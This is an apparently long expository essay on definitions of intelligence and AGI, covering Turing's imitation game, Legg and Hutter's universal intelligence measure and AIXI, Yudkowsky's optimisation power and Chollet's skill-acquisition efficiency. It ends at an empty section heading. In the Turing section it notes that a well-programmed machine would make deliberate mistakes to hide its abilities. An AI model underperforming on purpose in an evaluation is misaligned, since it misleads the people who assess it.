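# What intelligence is, whether it can be general, and whether humans can understand minds more capable than their own

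## What is being defined, and what it would mean to understand a mind

In everyday use, intelligence is what makes a person good at reasoning, learning and solving problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s, but neither group has agreed on what it is. One question is what "intelligence" and "general intelligence" mean when applied to machines as well as people, and whether the idea of general intelligence makes sense. Another is whether people could understand a mind more capable than their own, or whether they face a cognitive horizon, a limit past which they could neither follow such a mind's reasoning nor predict its behavior.

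### A test in place of a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and remarked that answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to running an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator questions both, reads their typed answers and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

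In Turing's test, the interrogator communicates by typing, so looks and voices can't affect the judgement. The questions can cover almost anything, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning.

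Turing also saw that a machine might lose the game because it does something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. So passing is evidence of intelligence, but a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

The game also cannot rank anything above the human level, because it rewards a machine for hiding its advantages. A machine that answers hard sums instantly and correctly is easy to identify, so Turing expected a well-programmed player to make deliberate mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the answer to a sum comes after thirty seconds and is off by a hundred.

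### Seventy definitions

Other researchers went on writing definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many have little in common. The psychologist L. M. Terman defines intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems, and E. G. Boring, another psychologist, as whatever intelligence tests measure. Some contradict each other. Anne Anastasi calls intelligence a composite of several functions that a person needs to get on in a particular culture, while Arthur Jensen calls it a general factor that runs through every type of performance.

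Legg and Hutter nevertheless found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. They combined these into a one-sentence definition, which makes intelligence a measure of how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments". In their view, an agent couldn't succeed so widely without learning and understanding, so the definition implies both without mentioning them.

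The overlap is real but uneven. Most of the AI researchers in the collection mention goals, success or an environment, while many of the psychologists list faculties such as memory, judgement and imagination. Legg and Hutter's definition is probably closer to an engineer's idea of intelligence than to a psychologist's, and they grant that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

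### Agents, rewards and scores

The terms "agent" and "environment" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent acts again, trying to collect as much reward as it can.

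Legg and Hutter use a coin-tossing game as an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The player is the agent, and the environment is everything that produces the coins, tosses them and pays out. If the coins favour heads, a player who notices will earn more than one who guesses at random, so an agent generally has to learn how its environment works to do well. Because the reward comes from the environment, testers only have to specify a new environment to test an agent at something new.

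Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that nobody can apply this measure directly to a real system. In practice, testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

A benchmark score can hide the difference between a system's level of skill at a task and its generality, meaning the breadth of tasks it can attempt. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), the science writer George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any request.

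Pei Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that ability grows with experience. He would call the first "skill" and keep "intelligence" for something closer to the second. The distinction rarely causes trouble among people because they start with similar abilities, so whoever knows more at twenty has probably learned faster. Computers start with different abilities, and a program can score very high on the day its makers install it and never improve, so its score doesn't show whether it can learn.

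### Where the term AGI came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that self-replicating factories and advanced artificial general intelligence would upset the military balance between rival powers. Gubrud used the phrase to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do the work of a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

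Hardly anyone picked up the term from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later collected the definitions, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years afterwards. He liked the new term's echo of the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. He was less happy with "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

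The term was also a criticism of how narrow AI research had become. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks, such as playing chess, at which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else in the field and points out that some of the narrow projects later helped the whole field.

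The meaning of AGI has since drifted. Musser reports that many people now use the term to mean a machine far above the human level. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that when the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither defined it. The usual word for a mind far above the human level is "superintelligence", but that word is also used inconsistently. According to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), a US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call the entire field "super intelligence", in two words, which would apply the name to today's chatbots as well.

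### A yardstick for definitions

If no definition is simply correct, people who propose one need another way to defend it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed such a method in the mid-20th century for the word "probability". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), a January preprint, applies it to intelligence and credits Wang with the idea of adapting it. Carnap's method, which he called explication, replaces a vague everyday concept with a sharper one that science can use. He thought it was pointless to ask whether the replacement is true, so he used four criteria to judge whether it is satisfactory.

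The new concept should be similar to the old one, meaning that it fits most, though not necessarily all, of the cases where people already use the word. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and zoology is better for having excluded them. But defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would fail this requirement, however well it met the others.

A definition of intelligence should be exact. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary for defining intelligence by the ability to "understand", a word at least as unclear as "intelligence", and he distrusts definitions that rely on words like "broad" or "complex". He adds that when a definition is used to compare people and machines, its words must mean the same thing for both. "Memory" doesn't meet this requirement, because an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

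A definition should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps to state general laws, as the concept of temperature does in physics. Chen turns this into two checks. Researchers must be able to run the test with a reasonable amount of resources, and those who score better on it should tend to do better in similar situations outside it. An exact definition can still fail to be fruitful. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by a precise test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

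Last comes simplicity, which Carnap used mainly to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three.

Boring's definition shows how the criteria can conflict. "Intelligence is what the tests test" is fairly exact and has been very fruitful in the study of people. It does badly on similarity, because infants and dogs cannot sit the test and so would have no intelligence. It may also be less fruitful for machines, since a program trained on material much like the test can do well on it and poorly at everything else. Legg and Hutter's sentence fits ordinary use well, but it relies on "a wide range", the sort of inexact phrase Chen distrusts. Their formula replaces the phrase with something exact, but nobody can directly measure the quantity it defines.

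Carnap's criteria have limits. He didn't say how to weigh exactness against fruitfulness, and whether a concept is fruitful only becomes clear later. Chen is also judging definitions that compete with the one he recommends, his own, which is based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Carnap's work on probability may offer a more useful lesson. He concluded that people used the word for two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no wider concept covered both. Scholars who attacked each other's definitions of probability were often defining different things, and the same could easily be true of intelligence.

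### Four ways to understand a mind

Understanding a mind can mean predicting its actions, predicting their results, following its reasons and the concepts behind them, or knowing what its experience is like.

In chess, the first three can occur together or separately. In the chess problem from Turing's specimen dialogue, the questioner has only a king, on the edge of the board. The other side, which is to move, has a king two squares in front of the questioner's and a rook at the far edge. Someone who has just learned the game can predict the action (the rook comes down to the questioner's king's row), the outcome (checkmate) and the reason (the rook attacks along the row while its own king guards the squares ahead). In a full game against a modern chess program, the same beginner can be nearly certain that she will lose but has little idea what the program will play next. A strong player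 might be able to explain to her afterwards that an odd-looking sacrifice opened a path to her king, but the only explanation for some other move might be a list of variations too long for anyone to hold in mind.

Some failures to predict result only from haste. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him, and he blamed his own hurried calculations, which more patience would fix. A cognitive horizon would be a limit that no amount of patience, teaching or paper to work on could remove, so examples of people being baffled do not show that one exists. Turing also wanted the imitation game to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked, having built them largely by experiment.

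The fourth sense is the subject of Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which argues that a person could know all the physical facts about a bat's sonar and still not know what the bat's experience is like. That gap doesn't depend on the bat being more intelligent than people, so we can leave it aside in a dispute about more capable minds.

### Why the two questions belong together

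The question of whether people could understand a more capable mind changes with the definition of "capable". If it means skill at one task, people have lived with more capable systems since the first calculators, and nobody thinks calculators are beyond human understanding. If it means breadth, the question is about a system that outdoes people at most things, perhaps by methods people know well. If it means speed of learning, the system to worry about may be one that knows little today but will surpass its teachers by next month.

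Wang concludes from this that systems built on different ideas of intelligence cannot be ranked as more or less intelligent. He also declines to analyse superintelligence because, he says, its proponents specify only that it is superhuman and incomprehensible. That complaint is fair against anyone who defines superintelligence as incomprehensible, since the definition then settles whether people could understand it. It is weaker against someone who first says what the system is better at and then asks whether people could follow it.

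Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success across many environments, and the AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Others measure machines against the range of human abilities. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in people or in machines. On whether humans can understand minds more capable than their own, the philosopher Colin McGinn holds that a type of mind can be permanently unable to grasp certain concepts, while his opponents hold that human understanding has no fixed limit. A narrower claim, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is that nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do. This leaves open how much they can know about where its actions will lead.

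## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't specify how wide the range is or how much success in one environment makes up for failure in another, but the formula in *Universal Intelligence* specifies both.

### The formula, term by term

The formula uses the Greek letters π for an agent, which can even be a person pressing buttons, and μ for an environment.

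Legg and Hutter's range includes every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. These can involve chance, because a program can specify the odds of a coin toss without specifying the result. Legg and Hutter leave out all other environments because no computer could run them as tests and most have no pattern for an agent to learn. They think this restriction matters little, since no known law of physics involves a process that a computer couldn't simulate in principle.

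The next term, V(π, μ), is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a round. The first leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers often deal with this by shrinking each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. At 5 per cent a round, though, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead than that. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, however many rounds there are, so V is always between 0 and 1.

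We must now combine an agent's results from different environments into one total. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. (Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages that treat all problems alike, don't apply to the formula.) Their reason is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong. If simple environments count most, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average.

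An intelligent agent won't do well every time. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to a series of $10 notes and hands each one over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A dim player who says no survives by luck, and Legg and Hutter don't want a measure of intelligence to reward that.

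To put a number on simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program with a loop can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have a very high K, because the program would have to contain practically the whole list. For an environment, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 1 bit has a weight of 1/2, one of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one of 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth. The complete formula is:

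Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sign Σ means adding up over all computable environments. Legg and Hutter call the total, Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It excels in one environment, which has a tiny weight because it is fairly complex, and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score. Human brains are specialised for human senses, and some learning algorithms may outperform people in abstract environments.

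The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. An environment could be intricate and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter accept this because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the whole environment, including parts that have no effect on reward.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects basing the definition on Occam's razor. The objection seems reasonable, because a preference for simple explanations helps an agent only if its surroundings are mostly simple, and Legg and Hutter build that assumption into their score.

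### AIXI, the agent with the top score

The agent that maximises Υ is called AIXI, and Hutter defined it before he and Legg proposed the measure. Before each action, AIXI works out how likely it is to be in each computable environment, given the environment's simplicity and everything that has happened so far. It then considers every way the future could unfold and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

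Nobody can build AIXI, because nobody can compute K. Being certain that a program is the shortest one that produces some result requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying them. Even if the values of K were known, working through all the possible futures would take far too long. So AIXI is useful as a precise theoretical account of perfect performance.

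AIXI's performance is perfect only relative to a set of starting assumptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent gets the highest possible score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, meaning it makes the best possible decisions given its evidence and the test's initial weights for how likely each environment is. AIXI gets the top score because it starts with those same weights.

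### Two agents and two reference machines

Those beliefs depend on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is a bit like choosing a programming language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* gives the example of Lisp, a language built around lists. On a Lisp-like machine, environments that are easy to describe with lists have short programs and therefore large weights. On a machine more like Prolog, which is built around logical rules, environments with a logical structure would get more weight.

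This can change how agents rank. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.8. On one machine, the first environment has a complexity of 1 bit and the second has a complexity of 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. On another machine, the complexities are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
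|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.425 |

On the first machine, A's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625, which makes A more than twice as intelligent as B. On the second machine, B is more than twice as intelligent as A, even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this holds beyond the toy example. It's to Hutter's credit that he helped to refute a claim made for his own measure. The proofs use two extreme environments that the formula has to include because both are computable. In "heaven" the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and in "hell" it gets nothing forever.

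Suppose AIXI is built for one reference machine. There is an environment in which its first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. When an examiner uses that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

One can also keep the examiner's machine and change AIXI's. For any computable policy, one can build a machine that gives a lot of weight to an environment where everything looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but the first departure leads to hell. Leike and Hutter call the resulting set of weights a dogmatic prior. An AIXI that starts with this prior will follow the policy as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so. It never finds out that departing is safe, because it would have to depart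 to find out. If the policy is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the others wrong, this AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

It follows that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on the examiner's original test. It also follows that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine.

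### Can a better choice of machine save the ranking?

Defenders of the measure can cite the invariance theorem. Any reference machine can run the programs of any other if it first receives a compiler that translates them. If the compiler is c bits long, switching machines can add at most c bits to the complexity of anything, and c doesn't depend on what is being described. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines.

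The theorem is enough for pure prediction. An ideal predictor of a computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine raises that limit by a fixed amount, which hardly matters in a long sequence. The predictor can always correct itself because it sees the next digit whatever it guessed. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so an initial error can last forever, as it does with the dogmatic AIXI.

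The theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same either. If a new machine added the same number of bits to every environment, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the order of the agents wouldn't change. But c is only an upper limit, and the actual change can vary between environments. Because K is an exponent in the formula, a change of c bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2^c. In the example with A and B, changes of 2 bits multiplied one weight by four and divided the other by four, which reversed the ranking. A compiler of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, allows weights to change by a factor of roughly 10^30, which could reverse any realistic lead one agent has over another.

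Another reply is that the machines in these proofs are absurd, and that a natural machine would give sensible results. *Universal Intelligence* concedes that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines. This is plausible, since nobody would choose a machine with a built-in threat to punish an agent forever for departing from a given policy.

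It is hard to define "natural". Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to identify the simplest universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that need short compilers to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule also might not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a dogmatic machine whose AIXI would obey the dogma for any expected reward above 0.001 needs only about 10 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The length of the compiler in the other direction depends partly on how complicated the dogma is, and a dogma such as "do nothing" is simple.

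Without weights, one could call an agent better only if it does at least as well as its rival in every environment and strictly better in at least one. By this standard, neither A nor B in the example is better. Leike and Hutter prove that the same holds for every pair of agents over the full range of computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, for either agent, some environment rewards its choice and punishes the other's. Ranking agents therefore requires weights, which in turn require a reference machine.

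One standard that doesn't depend on the machine requires an agent's average performance to eventually get as close as possible to the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that explores enough can meet this standard in every computable environment, but it can also meet it by falling into a trap, because it can't do any better once it is stuck somewhere with poor rewards and no way out.

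Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their proofs show that some machines give absurd rankings, but not that ordinary ones do. Even so, Υ is an exact quantity only after someone has chosen a machine, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

### A version that runs on a real computer

Experiments can partly settle whether ordinary machines give sensible rankings. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness built a computable version of the measure, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, bit by bit, and using each program as an environment. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so shorter programs automatically get more weight. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

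Legg and Veness's reference machine ran a tiny programming language called BF, which has eight commands for moving along a tape, changing the number at the current position, reading, writing and looping. They added a command that produces random numbers. Since no general method can determine which programs will stop, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

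Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. The simplest acted at random. The next simplest tracked which action had earned the highest average reward and ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how valuable each action is in each situation. The most elaborate was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its complex model of the environment takes a long time to learn, but the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's score also rose steadily as it used more computation to search ahead.

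This is decent evidence that the idea can work in practice, though the test was easy. All the agents were general-purpose learners, and most were refinements of others on the list, so the expected order was fairly obvious. The ranking held after small changes to the machine, such as a larger set of symbols, but Legg and Veness did not try a machine that differed substantially from BF. They admit that they therefore had only one data point on what they call perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

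Legg and Veness also did not test people, but they mention a related experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small environments with random patterns. Legg and Veness suspect that the patterns suited algorithms better than humans. If so, the result shows how much a comparison between people and machines depends on the choice of environments. The environments in AIQ are also strange. Nearly 40 per cent of the acceptable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many environments with programs of about 30 symbols made no sense to the researchers who looked at them. A high AIQ score may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would do in an office or a forest. Legg and Veness suggest that a reference machine modelled on the real world would fit better, but it would be much harder to build.

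### Optimisation power

A different way to measure success is to ask how unlikely a result would be if nobody were trying to bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, develops this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts with an agent's preferences, which rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure that gives each set of outcomes a size. If there are finitely many outcomes, the measure can count them. He then takes the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share.

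An agent scores 1 bit if it achieves an outcome in the best half of possible outcomes, 2 bits for the best quarter, and about 20 bits for the best millionth, because halving something 20 times leaves roughly a millionth of it. Unlike Υ, this measure doesn't require a sum over environments or a reward signal.

Scoring optimisation in bits requires a measure over outcomes, and the score can depend heavily on which measure is used. Suppose someone puts ten books on a shelf in alphabetical order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders is right, so if all orders count equally, the person has exerted nearly 22 bits of optimisation. But if the shelf belongs to a careful librarian and would have been in order half the time anyway, the person has exerted only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the second kind of comparison explicit with a default distribution, which describes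 what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Choosing that default is much like choosing a reference machine, because the formula doesn't determine the choice and different choices can put different agents ahead.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the number of bits seems to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else. The bookshelf example supports this objection, since the score rises to 61 bits with 20 books even though the person sorting them uses the same alphabet and method. Another reader pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked how the measure could distinguish them from intelligence.

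Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he replied that he didn't equate it with bits of optimisation in some arbitrary domain. The "cross-domain" requirement rules out a computer that can only play chess, much as the sum over environments does for Legg and Hutter. To account for efficiency, he would divide optimisation power by the resources an agent needs, or by the amount of optimisation that went into making it, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. A billionaire who gets what she wants by spending a fortune would then score lower than someone who gets it with very little.

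Which program scores better can depend on which resources count. Suppose one program achieves 40 bits in 10 seconds with 1 gigabyte of memory, and another achieves 30 bits in 5 seconds with 2 gigabytes. The first achieves more bits per gigabyte, but the second achieves more per second. In a comment on a 2012 repost of the essay, MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway suggested bits per second but noted that a faster clock would raise the score, even though speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold wouldn't make it intelligent. A participant in another forum discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, argued that resources such as memory and processor time already count implicitly. That is true only if wasting them leads to an outcome the agent prefers less.

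The work that went into making the agent is even harder to count. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers built it once, whereas the machine has to search for good moves again in every game. He also grants that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal to compare practical methods with, which makes it much like Υ.

### Brute force and understanding

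Legg and Hutter disagree with Yudkowsky about whether using fewer resources makes something more intelligent. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. They consider efficiency an important goal for engineers but not part of intelligence.

This leaves them open to an old objection. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. It could pass Turing's test, yet it seems to have no intelligence. A lookup table can also score well on Υ. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Their proof uses a table of what AIXI would do in every possible situation up to some point. After that point the agent can do anything, because so little reward is left.

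In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent with a very high score solves problems, only that it can solve a huge range of them. They take the same view of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese answers by following a rulebook. They argue that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, their measure, Υ, already includes its effect. If understanding doesn't affect performance anywhere, they don't see what practical difference it could make, or even how to define it.

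Block's table is easy to dismiss as a worry about real machines. If an agent can receive any of ten different signals in each round, a table covering 100 rounds needs about 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any agent that fits inside the universe and does well in many environments must use a shorter method that exploits patterns. The table is a stronger objection to how the definition uses the word "intelligence", because most people would say that the intelligence belonged to whoever worked out the entries. A definition that gives the table the highest possible score departs from ordinary use.

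The answer about understanding works for the full formula, which covers every computable environment and so leaves none in which a lack of understanding could show up later. In any actual test, an examiner sees an agent in a limited number of environments, say a few thousand, and has to guess how it will do in others. Two agents can get the same score, one by finding the pattern and the other by memorising cases, but only the first is likely to do well in a new environment. How an agent gets its answers is therefore evidence about its universal intelligence, even if Legg and Hutter are right to leave it out of the definition.

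The formula partly accounts for learning. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent that learns quickly from its data will collect more reward, so it gets a higher Υ than a slow learner. But an agent whose makers built in the knowledge gets the same Υ if it collects the same reward, so Υ doesn't make the distinction Wang and Chollet want between skill and the ability to learn.

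## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data, but the system may be no better than before at anything new. He concludes that a measure of intelligence has to account for the built-in knowledge and training data used to reach a level of skill, as well as the skill itself.

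Deep Blue's chess skill came mostly from knowledge its makers built in. Chollet's example of skill gained from data is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of its release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. In the extreme case, a program could store a vast number of game situations with a good move for each, and in any new situation copy the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would handle the unfamiliar no better than it did at the start.

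Like Wang, Chollet thinks skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, since people have to learn games like chess. A chess program's skill is evidence of its programmers' intelligence, and he thinks the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof.

### What the formula counts

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For one task and one course of training, his formula comes to:

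value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula includes only the courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill, weights each by its probability, and averages the result over all tasks in the scope.

The scope is the set of tasks that count, and the value is how much skill at each one matters. Whoever applies the formula chooses both. The other quantities are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, starting from the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the amount of relevant new information that training offers the system, divided by the program's length.

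Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing, given the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet describes this as the share that training explains, but his equation gives the share left over.) In one of his examples, a system has to label points on a line after being trained that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a preference for simple explanations, whereas Chollet thinks the simplest program that fits past data can discard information the system will need later.

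Suppose two systems reach the same skill, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. Both start with a fifth of the solution built in. Generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, and value and skill are set at 1. On average, each example contains new information worth 8 per cent of the solution. The first system learns all of it. The second learns so little from each example that nearly everything in the next one is still new to it. A third system has the whole solution built in.

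| System | Examples | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 800 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| Built-in solution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this formula, the fast learner is about 800 times as intelligent as the slow one, and the system with the built-in solution has no intelligence. The formula lowers a learner's score for the amount of information it receives, not the number of examples. If the slow learner had learned everything from its first 10 examples and the other 9,990 had only repeated the same information, the two learners would have equal scores.

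Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score in two ways, since it raises the priors and reduces the generalisation difficulty. That seems harsh, because Chollet also thinks that people learn efficiently because of what they are born with. He advises comparing only systems with similar priors. Like Υ, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly and it needs a reference machine. The choice of machine could change the result a great deal for a small task, because a compiler between two machines could be longer than the solution itself.

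### Scarce resources and novel goals

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, such as computing time and memory, and he sees an overlap with Chollet's definition. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then settles into a fixed way of responding, but adaptation in Wang's sense never stops. Chollet's formula ignores how much computation a system uses, although he lists computing, time, energy and risk as factors that others could add. A system that needed a power station to learn from 10 examples would do well by Chollet's formula but badly by Wang's standard.

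In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) start from psychology and define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, through perception and thought in people and through computation in machines. They specify "maximal" because people don't always use the ability they have. Overall intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. To test intelligence, they require a standardised task that is new to the test-taker and has objectively correct answers. They class success at familiar tasks as achievement or expertise, and in 2024 they thought AI systems had shown far more of those than of intelligence.

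Critics object that Chollet's definition is about learning, which is only one part of intelligence. Repeating back a long string of digits takes hardly any learning, yet psychologists count memory span as part of intelligence. Chollet says his definition covers memory, though presumably only insofar as memory helps a system acquire skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of his work written as a dialogue, sensibly concludes that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by the word.

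The definitions lead to different ratings of a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle after a million informative mistakes and a month of computing, and then never improves again. Gignac and Szodorai could give it full credit for reaching a novel goal. Chollet would rate it lower because of the mistakes, and Wang would do so because of the computing and because it stopped learning.

### Coloured grids

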